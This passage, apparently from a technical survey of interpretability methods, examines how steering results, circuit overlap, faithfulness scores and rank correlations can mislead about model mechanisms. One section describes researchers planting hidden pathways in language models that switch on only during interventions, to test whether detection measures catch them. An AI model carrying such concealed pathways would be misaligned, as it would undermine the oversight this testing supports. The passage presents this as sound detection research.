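where $w_j$ is its weight and the two averages are its mean activation in 2,000 evaluation sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the difference between them is mostly noise and its sign is close to random. The average score can then have the wrong sign even if the weight is right. SHAP scores for individual sentences don't have this problem, and they did predict direction better. When Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated active latents, the mean correlation with the signed effects was 0.14 for sentence-level scores and $-0.31$ for averaged ones.

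### Steerability and reversed effects

Averages can mislead in steering experiments too. Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality or behaviour. They added each vector at seven strengths from $-1.5$ to 1.5 and measured the logit difference between the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't. Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits the results, which estimates how much the logit difference rises per unit of strength. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

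On several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect for almost half of the inputs. A vector with a slope of 3 on 60 percent of inputs and $-2$ on the other 40 percent would have an average slope of 1, the same as a vector with a slope of 1 on every input. Some of the variation came from the format of the question. For example, a vector might work better when the desired answer was option A, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the options when they built the vectors.

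*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points out that a slope also combines how large an effect a vector can have with how much strength it needs. Suppose strength $\alpha$ has an effect of $E\alpha/(D+\alpha)$, where $E$ is the largest possible effect and $D$ is the strength that produces half of it. A vector with $E = 4$ and $D = 2$ has the same slope near zero as one with $E = 8$ and $D = 4$, but at a strength of 4 their effects are about 2.7 and 4.

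Increasing the steering strength doesn't reliably fix unresponsive inputs. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts hardly responded at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 almost always moved the logit difference, but it often made the text incoherent or off topic.

Researchers disagree about whether activations can predict which behaviours will steer well. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering was more reliable when the activations for positive and negative examples were better separated along the vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship between separation and steering across 50 behaviours, with an $R^2$ of 0.002. The results may differ because Braun used a discriminability index, which accounts for the spread of the activations,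 whereas the later work used the size of the difference.

Separating texts well doesn't guarantee that a component steers in the right direction either. Inference-time intervention, a widely used method, ranks attention heads by how well their activations distinguish texts with a concept from texts without it, then steers the top $k$. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found heads that distinguish the texts well but steer backwards on average. In the language model Olmo 3, for example, adding a direction that pointed towards short-sighted answers made the answers less short-sighted.

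They found such heads while testing three models and five concepts. To detect these heads without generating text, they steered one head and checked later heads that also distinguish the concept. They reversed the sign of the push if the later heads' activations moved away from the concept. This improved inference-time intervention in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9 to 138 percent. The original ranking did not reveal the problem, because a head can separate the two kinds of text almost perfectly and still push the wrong way.

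### One latent at several strengths

Researchers often label a latent from its top examples and then check the label by steering at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this is only one cell of a larger grid, and propose a fuller procedure:

1. Steer with the latent at several positive and negative strengths, and check at each one that the text is still coherent.
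2. Choose other highly ranked latents whose directions are nearly perpendicular to it.
3. Steer with all of them together, on related and unrelated prompts.
4. Steer with random directions that distort the activations by about the same amount.

One latent in the small language model Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because its top examples contained phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers steered with it on questions such as "Are you sentient?":

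| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Amplifying this direction reduced disclaimers, which should not happen if the direction simply controlled them. At $+500$ the model instead wrote about being deep in contemplation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes how the model behaves at ordinary activations (an "activation regime"), not the effect of the direction as a whole. However, only 12 of the 96 answers at $+500$ met their standard for intact text, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

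Steering a similar latent in Gemma 2 gave a cleaner result, with 89 percent of the answers intact at a strength of $-200$. The share with a disclaimer fell from 97 to 61 percent, and the share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 6 to 100 percent. The drop in disclaimers fits the label, because a negative strength suppresses the latent. The label does not cover the shift to "we", so it is incomplete but not wrong. The evidence from Qwen contradicts the label more directly but comes from worse text. A screen of 50 latents in Qwen found no other convincing case, and the researchers did not estimate how common such latents are.

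Testing latents one at a time can also miss their combined effects. Suppressing any one of three Qwen latents at $-500$ left recipes and repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three produced meaningless placeholder codes in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions and 0 of 360 for five other sets of three latents. A ranking by individual effect would not show this joint effect. But some of the difference may come from the larger total distortion. One of the latents alone, at about the same total distortion, produced the codes in 1 of 90 texts, and the confidence interval for that rate overlaps slightly with the interval for all three.

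These strengths also push activations far outside their normal range. In the comparison with random directions, the steered activations were about 1.5 times as long as the originals and had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with them. Later layers may never receive such activations from ordinary text, so steering, like activation patching, can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Checks for repeated words and very short answers can miss the damage, and in some settings they flagged nothing even though the variety of words had fallen to about a third of normal. Khan and colleagues discarded about 24 percent of their outputs at one layer as degenerate. An effect that appears only at extreme strengths is therefore weak evidence about a latent's normal role.

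### Different directions with the same effect

Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue this for small pushes, where the change in the logits is approximately linear:

$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations. If some non-zero vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then

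$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect on the logits. Any multiple of $v_0$ works too, so infinitely many directions are equivalent. The set of all such $v_0$ is called the null space of $J$.

The proof assumes that the later layers are smooth enough for the linear approximation, that the prompts are varied enough to show different degrees of the trait, and that steering can affect the output. It also requires a non-zero $v_0$, which exists only if the rank of $J$ is lower than the number of activations. $J$ could have full rank, because language models usually have many more logits than activations at a word position. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite evidence that the effective rank is low, but this only shows that some directions have a tiny effect, while the proof requires directions with no effect.

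$J$ also changes from prompt to prompt. In a model with two activations and one output, $J$ might be (2, 0) on one prompt and (2, 1) on another. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 3) would then both change the output by 2 on the first prompt, but by 2 and 5 respectively on the second. Two vectors have the same effect on every prompt only if their difference has no effect on any prompt.

The experiments don't show that such differences exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from how activations varied over 200 prompts, not from $J$. 200 activation vectors can vary in at most 199 directions, so in a model with 2,048 activations, this method would classify at least 90 percent of directions as unused even if all of them affected the output.

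They also added random perpendicular directions to steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness. This mostly changed the automatic trait scores little, but it did change the logits. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular direction moved them by another 40.9, although the effect on formality was similar with and without it.

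The experiments support the narrower conclusion that a trait score alone isn't enough to identify one steering vector. Braun similarly found that vectors built from different kinds of prompts pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. So if the film company's old steering direction raises the new classifier's scores by the same amount as before, the company can keep using it for that purpose, but it can't infer that the new classifier represents praise along the same direction as the old one.

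Steering can also work with a latent that is never active when the relevant feature is present. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a small artificial network that stored some pairs of features as opposite directions. Because latents can't have negative activations, a latent that is active for one feature of a pair may stay at zero for the other. Ablating the latent then has no effect on the other feature, but steering along its direction with the right sign strongly affects it. Bal found five pairs like this. A ranking by ablation effect would put the latent last for the feature that doesn't activate it, while a ranking by steering effect would put it near the top.

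## Circuits with the same parts and different behaviour

Ablating or steering one component shows how it affects the output, but not which other components it works through. Researchers use circuit analysis to look for those connections. They also tend to report the results as ordinal summaries, such as the 20 most important attention heads or the top 300 connections, and often compare two circuits by counting shared items.

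### From edge scores to a circuit

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tested how informative such counts are. They treated the language model GPT-2 small as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and MLPs (the layers that contain its neurons). An edge connects each node to every later node that receives its output, for a total of 32,491 edges.

Each task consists of pairs of prompts, with an original and a corrupted version in each pair. In indirect-object identification, for example, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave something to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". The corrupted version replaces the second "John" with a third name, which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

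Patching in the corrupted signals one edge at a time would be slow, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(s)$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt $s$, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. The score is therefore the change in $u$'s output multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to that change. The estimate fails if the loss is flat at the original prompt but changes further along the path to the corrupted one. Hanna and colleagues' own method, EAP-IG, reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over five steps between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does for inputs.

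The simplest way to get a circuit is to keep the $n$ edges with the largest absolute scores. This can leave nodes with no input or no output, so Hanna and colleagues instead start from the model's output and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Both procedures produce a set of edges without their scores.

To measure faithfulness, they run the model on the original prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted signal. If $m$ is the resulting performance, $b$ the full model's performance on the original prompts and $b'$ its performance on the corrupted ones, then

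$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model does on corrupted prompts. The meaning of scores in between depends on the task. When GPT-2 small has to name the country for a capital city, its average logit difference is 6.12 on original prompts and $-6.72$ on corrupted ones, so a circuit with no preference between the right and wrong country would score 0.52. For indirect-object identification, where the two values are 3.80 and 0.03, a circuit with no preference would score about 0.

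A circuit's score also depends on the replacement signal. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a circuit for indirect-object identification in a small Llama model that scored 1.00 on a patching test but 0.24 when it ran alone. Another circuit scored 0.89 on the patching test and $-0.35$ alone. Its logit difference when it ran alone was $-0.57$, compared with 1.69 for the full model, so the wrong name got the higher logit. A score with a minimum of 0 would have hidden this reversal.

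### Recovering the nodes but not the behaviour

EAP recovers most of the nodes in the circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand for two of the tasks, but this overlap doesn't guarantee that an EAP circuit is faithful. For indirect-object identification, Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90 percent of the known nodes had a faithfulness of 0 percent.

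In the Greater-Than task, the model has to complete the end year of a war with a year later than its start. The equivalent circuit for this task was 51 percent faithful. In the full model, the total probability of valid years exceeds that of invalid years by 0.81, while a faithfulness of 51 percent corresponds to a margin of only about 0.19.

They compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks, along with circuits built from the true patching effect of each edge:

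| Task | What the model has to produce | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object identification | The recipient's name | Patching soon exceeds 0.8; EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6 |
| Gender bias | The stereotyped pronoun for a profession | All exceed 0.8; patching leads up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | A later year | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capital–Country | The country for a capital | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 |
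| Subject–verb agreement | "are" after "keys", for example | EAP stays completely unfaithful until 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy | A category, such as gems for diamonds | EAP gets about halfway with 2,000 edges; a version of EAP-IG becomes fully faithful |

EAP failed on subject–verb agreement largely because its circuit lacked one edge, which connects the input to the first MLP. The other methods gave this edge a high score, but EAP did not. At around 250 edges, the EAP circuit shared more nodes and edges with the patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but it was far less faithful. Overlap counts the missing edge as one item among hundreds, although the rest of the circuit depends on it.

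### Measures that favoured the worse method

Hanna and colleagues also compared each method's scores with the true patching effects. Kendall's tau over all the edges was significantly higher for EAP, the method that generally gave less faithful circuits. Pearson correlation was higher for EAP-IG on every task, with values above 0.8. The overlap between a method's top $n$ edges and the top $n$ by true effect was also higher for EAP-IG, but only when $n$ was below about 50.

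As in the earlier example with 1,000 components, tau mostly reflects the order of the many edges that barely matter. Pearson correlation depends much more on the few edges with large effects, which largely determine whether a circuit works.

Not every size measure is better than every rank measure. The average error of the estimated effects also didn't separate the methods clearly, because both methods' errors were much larger than the difference between them. Unimportant edges dominate an average over all the edges, just as they dominate tau. The useful comparisons gave more weight to the edges with the largest effects, and one of these comparisons, the overlap of short top-$n$ lists, was ordinal.

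### Overlap between tasks

Researchers also use overlap to judge whether a model solves two tasks in the same way. To test this, Hanna and colleagues added two variants of Greater-Than and a task that reverses Capital–Country. For each of the nine tasks, they took the smallest circuit they had found with at least 85 percent faithfulness and ran it on the other tasks. The Jaccard overlap between two circuits correlated with faithfulness across tasks at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges.

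These correlations are high partly because the extreme cases are easy to predict. Circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks, and nearly identical circuits usually do. Moderate overlap was much less informative. The Hypernymy and Capital–Country circuits had a node overlap of 0.58. The Hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital–Country, but the Capital–Country circuit had only 0.2 on Hypernymy. The circuits for two of the Greater-Than tasks had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task.

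Jaccard overlap is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted the difference between 0.61 and 0.2. The Hypernymy circuit's much larger size partly explains that difference. The share of one circuit that the other contains does depend on direction, but this measure overestimated the similarity of other pairs, such as Greater-Than and Hypernymy. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each edge by its importance, which would require researchers to publish edge scores along with their circuits.

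Overlap can also be high because the parts are large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the top 10 percent of components for different tasks. In Gemma 2 models, with EAP-IG, the overlap between any two tasks was 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect-object identification were identical. Among circuits made of individual neurons, the average overlap never exceeded 0.12. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same MLP but almost entirely different neurons within it.

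### Connections that change during fine-tuning

The same problem affects comparisons of one model before and after further training. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, and for comparison GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, on mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly. The five types of task were addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. They saved the model at eleven points (checkpoints 0 to 10) and used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5 percent of the edges at each. Their change rate is

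$$\text{change rate} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{10}}{10\,N}$$

where $c_1$ is the number of nodes or edges that changed between checkpoints 0 and 1, $c_2$ the number that changed between checkpoints 1 and 2, and so on, and $N$ is the number in the first circuit. In the three tasks they discuss in detail, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes in the other two models and when they trained all the weights instead of a small set of added ones. A list of important heads and MLPs would therefore have understated how much the circuits changed.

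Some of this gap is inevitable, because a node stays on the list as long as it has at least one edge. An attention head with 20 edges in the circuit could have 19 of them replaced and still count as unchanged. The rates also average changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so an edge that disappears and later reappears counts as two changes.

Some of the edge changes may also be noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that EAP-IG can find significantly different circuits in the same model when researchers draw a new sample of prompts. But Wang and colleagues have evidence that the changes carry real information. When they gave extra trainable weights to the five layers where edge scores had changed most, accuracy on sums with numbers up to 300 reached 82.7 percent, compared with 77.5 percent when they gave the same number of trainable weights to five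 random layers.

High faithfulness at every checkpoint doesn't show that the computation stayed the same. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on those sums from 18 to about 80 percent, while the circuits' faithfulness stayed above 70 percent. Each faithfulness score compares a circuit with the model it came from, so a circuit can be faithful to a model that usually gets the sums wrong.

The choice of cut-off can decide whether two models appear to share a circuit. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions on prompts that conflict with what the models learned in training. The table gives the Jaccard overlap of their top edges:

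| Model family | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Gemma | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

In all three families, the two versions share eight of their top ten edges, but Qwen's versions share only about 520 of their top 1,000. The paper fixes the cut-off at 50 in advance so that nobody can choose it to suit a conclusion. The attention-head rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.82 to 0.91 on the paper's main measure, so a reader who saw only those correlations would have little reason to suspect that Qwen's edges had changed so much.

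*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* reports that the base and instruction-tuned versions of its models share about 65 percent of their top edges. It also runs the circuit from one version inside the other and measures faithfulness, so it doesn't rely on overlap alone to show that the circuits do the same thing.

Even identical edges can carry different signals, because training changes the weights. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses extra training to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges. In the median case, all the remaining edges were already in the circuit found in the original model, compared with 8 percent for a random set of edges. The paper notes that this overlap cannot show that the computation is unchanged, so it also compares outputs. The condensed circuit gave the original model's answer on a median of 96.5 percent of test examples. The median KL divergence, which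 measures the difference between two probability distributions, was 0.215. If a model has two possible next words and the probability of the likelier one falls from 0.90 to 0.61, the divergence is about 0.21, but the words stay in the same order.

The path information takes through a model can also change while the behaviour persists. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B. The model learns agreement early. At first, an attention head in layer 15 carries most of the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, but later in training a head in layer 13 takes over. At the same time, the neurons in the circuit change which head they work with. A test of agreement alone would not detect this change.

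### Different circuits for the same task

Low overlap is not good evidence of different mechanisms either, because one model can contain many circuits that pass the same test. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes earlier work by Méloux and colleagues, who studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate circuit. They typically found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds signs of the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

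Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such alternatives deliberately. After finding one circuit in GPT-2, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. For indirect-object identification, the two searches found circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both produced the right name every time, even with all other edges set to zero, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1 percent. This overlap is small, but about twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance.

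Chen and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times. The circuits averaged about 930 edges. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all of them. They conclude that the circuits don't converge on a common core. But those 11 edges were more than 90 percent accurate on their own, so what the circuits share is nearly enough to do the task. Overlap makes these circuits look more different than they are because it ignores how much each edge contributes.

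Chen and colleagues reduced the 11 edges to three, which run from the input to the first MLP, from there to one attention head, and from that head to the output. On their own, these three edges reached 86.7 percent accuracy. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier reduced their average accuracy to 52.3 percent, and a search that could not use the three edges found no circuit above 80 percent. The researchers found accurate circuits without them only by searching separately for each of the two orders in which the names can appear.

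That exception suggests the task may not have a single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods average edge scores over a set of prompts and return one circuit, which assumes the model handles every prompt the same way. If half the prompts use one route and half another, the averaged ranking will mix the two. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* likewise finds that differently worded templates activate distinct circuits, and analyses each template separately.

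The number of circuits that pass also depends on how strict the test is. Chen and colleagues count an answer as correct if the right name is more probable than the wrong one, so a circuit that puts the right name ahead by 0.1 logits scores the same as one that puts it ahead by 4. They also tried another search method with two different goals. When the circuits only had to get the task right, the lowest overlap between any two was 0.064. When they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, it was 0.34. Part of the apparent variety therefore comes from testing only which of two names is more probable.

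Technical settings can have an equally large effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that on the Greater-Than task in a Llama model, combining edge scores by their median instead of their sum and changing the type of patching reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.086, even though the model had not changed. Anyone comparing circuits from two models therefore needs to use the same settings for both and to know how much the circuits vary for a single model.

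### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Overlap can't settle which circuit is better, and Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness can also be a poor basis for choosing between circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness by the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. On new prompts, they checked how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model (or, for Greater-Than, a valid year).

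They compared pairs of circuits from the same search method on four language-model tasks. With ordinary patching, faithfulness ranked the circuit that did worse on new prompts higher in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method. They call this an "objective-level recovery gap", because a better search cannot help if the score ranks the better circuit lower once the search has found it.

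In these reversals, the preferred circuit was usually only slightly worse, by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Using zeros instead of the patched signals raised the share of reversals to between 38 and 44 percent, and for one method the preferred circuit was worse by an average of almost 12 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the altered signals the circuit receives from the rest of the model. They selected 100 reversals that also appeared on new prompts and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, the better circuit then ranked higher on faithfulness. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 partial restorations for each pair, so these figures show that a suitable restoration usually exists but don't show that a typical one would work.

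Which circuit counts as "worse" also depends on the measure, and agreement on the answer is an ordinal one. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives 0.99 and 0.01. Only the second agrees with the model's answer, but the first is much closer to the model's probabilities, with a KL divergence of 0.0008 compared with 1.57. Choosing the first would count as a loss of faithfulness if faithfulness is measured by agreement, although it seems the better choice for understanding the model's computation. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two criteria can differ in this way. The larger losses are harder to explain this way, because they require the answers to differ on many prompts.

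### Rank correlations for attribution graphs

Some researchers build circuits from learned features instead of whole heads and MLPs. An attribution graph shows how much each active feature contributes to later features on one prompt. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) presents such graphs for the image generator FLUX.1. The features come from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input.

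To test a graph, Mazur and colleagues took the 30 features with the most influence on the others, ablated each one in the original image generator and measured how the other 29 changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.68 across 51 graphs for image features and 0.55 across 35 graphs for text features. The Pearson correlations were higher, at 0.77 and 0.74. They call the 0.68 comparable to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues reported in 2025 for a language model, in a similar but not identical test.

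This is better evidence than agreement between two attribution methods, because the ablations measure actual effects in the original model. If some order-preserving rescaling would make the predicted and actual effects jointly normal, a Spearman correlation of 0.68 means the graph orders about 75 percent of pairs of effects correctly, and 0.72 means about 76 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The graphs are therefore useful for deciding which features to test first.

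The graphs are less useful for predicting the result of a test. The predicted influence has no unit, so it doesn't indicate how far a feature's activation will change. Pairs with similar predicted influence often had actual effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. The higher Pearson values come mainly from a few very influential pairs, which the graphs predict well. Influence is also a sum over all the paths between two features, so a graph can get the total about right while dividing it wrongly among the paths.

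The average also doesn't apply to every graph. Individual correlations for image features ranged from 0.35 to 0.90, and the graphs came from the paper's own case studies, not a random sample. The test covers only the 30 most influential features. In the simplified graphs for image features, error terms contributed an average of 30 percent of the activity that the graph is meant to explain. These terms stand for whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct and for features that the method didn't trace.

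The correlations also use absolute values, so they would be the same if the graph had the direction of every effect wrong. Mazur and colleagues tested direction in one case. In one graph, a feature active on the word "dog" appeared to suppress cat features. On prompts for a dog, weakening the dog features produced a cat in 1 of 36 images, and reversing the suppressing feature alone produced none. Doing both produced a cat in 13 of 36, even though the dog features were weakened less. Because the strengths differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the suppressing feature's contribution, but it supports the direction shown in the graph.

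## When rank agreement is adequate evidence

Suppose the film company's classifier has 144 attention heads, and the company ranks them by ablation effect before and after retraining. Kendall's tau is 0.98, so only 1 percent of the pairs have changed order. To conclude that the mechanism is preserved, the company also has to assume that:

1. the ranking responds to the kind of change that matters;
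2. the ranked items include the parts of the model that do the work;
3. the gaps between scores are small enough for a relevant change to reorder them;
4. the inputs make the model use the mechanism;
5. the signs of the effects and the connections between components have stayed the same.

Any of these can be false while tau stays high.

### Checking the assumptions

Some rankings barely depend on the model. Guided Backpropagation maps, for example, hardly changed when researchers randomised a network's weights. Researchers can test for this by making a known change to a copy of the model and checking whether the measure detects it. Liu and Chen (2026) did this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could switch on during an intervention, and Liu and Chen knew which interventions succeeded only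 because of them.

On a pronoun task, two common measures of how far a patched activation lies from natural ones were worse than chance at identifying those interventions, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. Liu and Chen's method restricts later neurons to their usual ranges and measures how much of the effect disappears. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways pushed single neurons outside those ranges, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed inside its range. Because a measure can pass a test with one planted change and fail with another, the planted change should resemble the one the company is worried about.

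A ranking of attention heads also leaves out the MLPs. Retraining could shift much of the computation to them without changing the order of the heads. Measuring faithfulness before and after retraining would reveal this. If the listed heads account for 90 percent of the behaviour before and 60 percent after, something outside the list has become more important.

A test can't detect a change in a mechanism that its inputs never trigger. Liu and Chen's planted pathways left all the original activations unchanged on the test prompts, so any ranking of those activations would have a tau of 1. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how much the choice of inputs matters when comparing speech models. They scored each model by how well the distances between its representations of different vowels matched the acoustic distances. In English, pre-trained models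 beat simple spectral features by 0.0545. But when the comparison used only five vowel categories, this lead differed by 0.146 on average between two random choices of categories. In Russian, a routine filter that discards very short vowels removed the vowel reduction that was the reason for including the language.

The company can keep the signs of its scores at no extra cost, but checking connections takes more runs of the model. Ablating head B shows its effect while head A works normally, and that effect may be different once A has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a direct test. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference when A's output is replaced by $u$ and B's by $v$, with 0 meaning that a head keeps its original output. Then

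$$T = \big[Y(u,v) - Y(u,0)\big] - \big[Y(0,v) - Y(0,0)\big]$$

is B's effect after A has changed minus B's effect before. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 normally, 1.0 with B replaced, 2.0 with A replaced and 1.5 with both replaced. B's effect is $-2.0$ while A is intact but only $-0.5$ afterwards, so $T$ is 1.5. Patching one head at a time doesn't generally provide $Y(u,v)$ or $Y(u,0)$, because B recomputes its output whenever A changes.

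Kadu and colleagues ran the test on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. They used heads that steer attention away from the repeated name as A, and heads that copy the remaining name to the output as B. In the median run, $T$ was typically 2.6 percent of B's usual effect, and the median across runs of its largest value was 17.4 percent. B's effect therefore mostly carried over. But because the test forces B's output, it doesn't measure how A influences what B writes, which is the main connection between these heads in the published circuit. Measuring that influence requires patching the connection.

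### Gaps that are neither too wide nor too narrow

The assumption about gaps is harder to satisfy than it looks. Scores separated by wide gaps can change a lot without changing the ranking, but if the gaps are narrow, measurement noise alone can reorder the scores.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, provide a way to measure the noise. Many attribution methods involve random sampling, so they run a method repeatedly on the same input and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. The separation between two features is 1 minus the overlap of their distributions, calculated like a Jaccard overlap. If both distributions are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means are $\Delta$ apart, the separation is

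$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one standard deviation gives a separation of 0.55, and a gap of two gives 0.81. A ranking is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features for which every pair is separated by at least a chosen threshold.

Researchers ran LIME, SHAP, DiCE (a method based on hypothetical changes to the input) and a random baseline 50 times on each of 50 examples from four datasets. For a random-forest model that predicts which customers will leave, the random baseline was at least as stable as DiCE on 96 percent of examples. SHAP's scores on two of the datasets were practically identical in every run, so all the features were perfectly separated.

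Perfectly separated scores can still differ too little to matter. If a method has no randomness, scores of 1.0000 and 1.0001 are perfectly separated. The measure also treats each feature's distribution separately, so if random variation moves two scores up and down together, their distributions can overlap heavily even though their order never changes. And it covers only noise from the attribution method on a fixed model, not differences between training runs.

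Suppose the company wants its ranking to respond when one head's effect changes by 0.2. This can happen only if another head's effect is less than 0.2 away in the direction of the change. By the same formula, a separation of 0.8 between the two heads requires a gap of about two standard deviations of the noise in each score, so that standard deviation has to be below about 0.1. A company that can measure effects this precisely can compare the values directly and gains nothing from the ranking.

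### Matching the claim to the evidence

Rankings are good enough for many purposes. For example, if a researcher uses one to decide which 20 heads to inspect first, a mistake wastes some time, but later tests can correct it. The table lists the evidence needed for different claims about the retrained classifier.

| Claim | Is a ranking enough? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| These heads are worth inspecting first | Yes | Ideally, a repeat with other inputs |
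| These heads matter most | Yes, if their scores are well separated | A check that the list includes all the important parts |
| They matter as much as before | No | Signed effects in output units, with intervals |
| The old alarm threshold still works | No | Activations and error rates near the threshold |
| They work through the same connections | No | Patching of single connections and of pairs of heads |
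| Steering will have the same effect | No | Steering of both models at the same strengths |

Even "these heads matter most" is a relative claim, because every ranking puts some heads first. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compares the effect of removing each edge in a circuit with a reference distribution. In one of the circuits tested, fewer than half of the edges had effects significantly different from that distribution.

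### The case for ranks

The best argument for ranks is that some quantities have no common unit. Khaous and Wisniewski compared speech models with different widths and unrelated dimensions, so a distance of 5 in one model had no particular meaning in another. They therefore correlated the order of the distances. They also added controls to make the resulting scores easier to interpret. Pre-trained models scored 0.90, compared with 0.50 for untrained versions of the networks, 0.85 for spectral features and 1.00 for a perfect match.

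Orderings can also be more reproducible than values. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged 28 English vowel categories into 12, the lead of a strong model over its untrained counterparts fell from 0.317 to 0.224, but the model stayed ahead. Changing the filter for short vowels or the distance formula also left the ranking of models largely intact, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. If an arbitrary choice can shrink a lead by almost a third, it is reasonable to report only which model is ahead. But rankings were less stable with only five vowel categories: the rankings from two random choices had an average correlation of 0.54, or 0.31 without the untrained and image-based controls. The ranking of languages was also unreliable.

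Ranks are also less sensitive to outliers. If ablating a head changes the output by 1 logit on 99 reviews and by 50 on one, the mean is 1.49. Ranking the effects limits that one review's influence, but so does taking the median, which is 1 and still in logits. The outlier is worth inspecting either way, since the model may be failing on that review.

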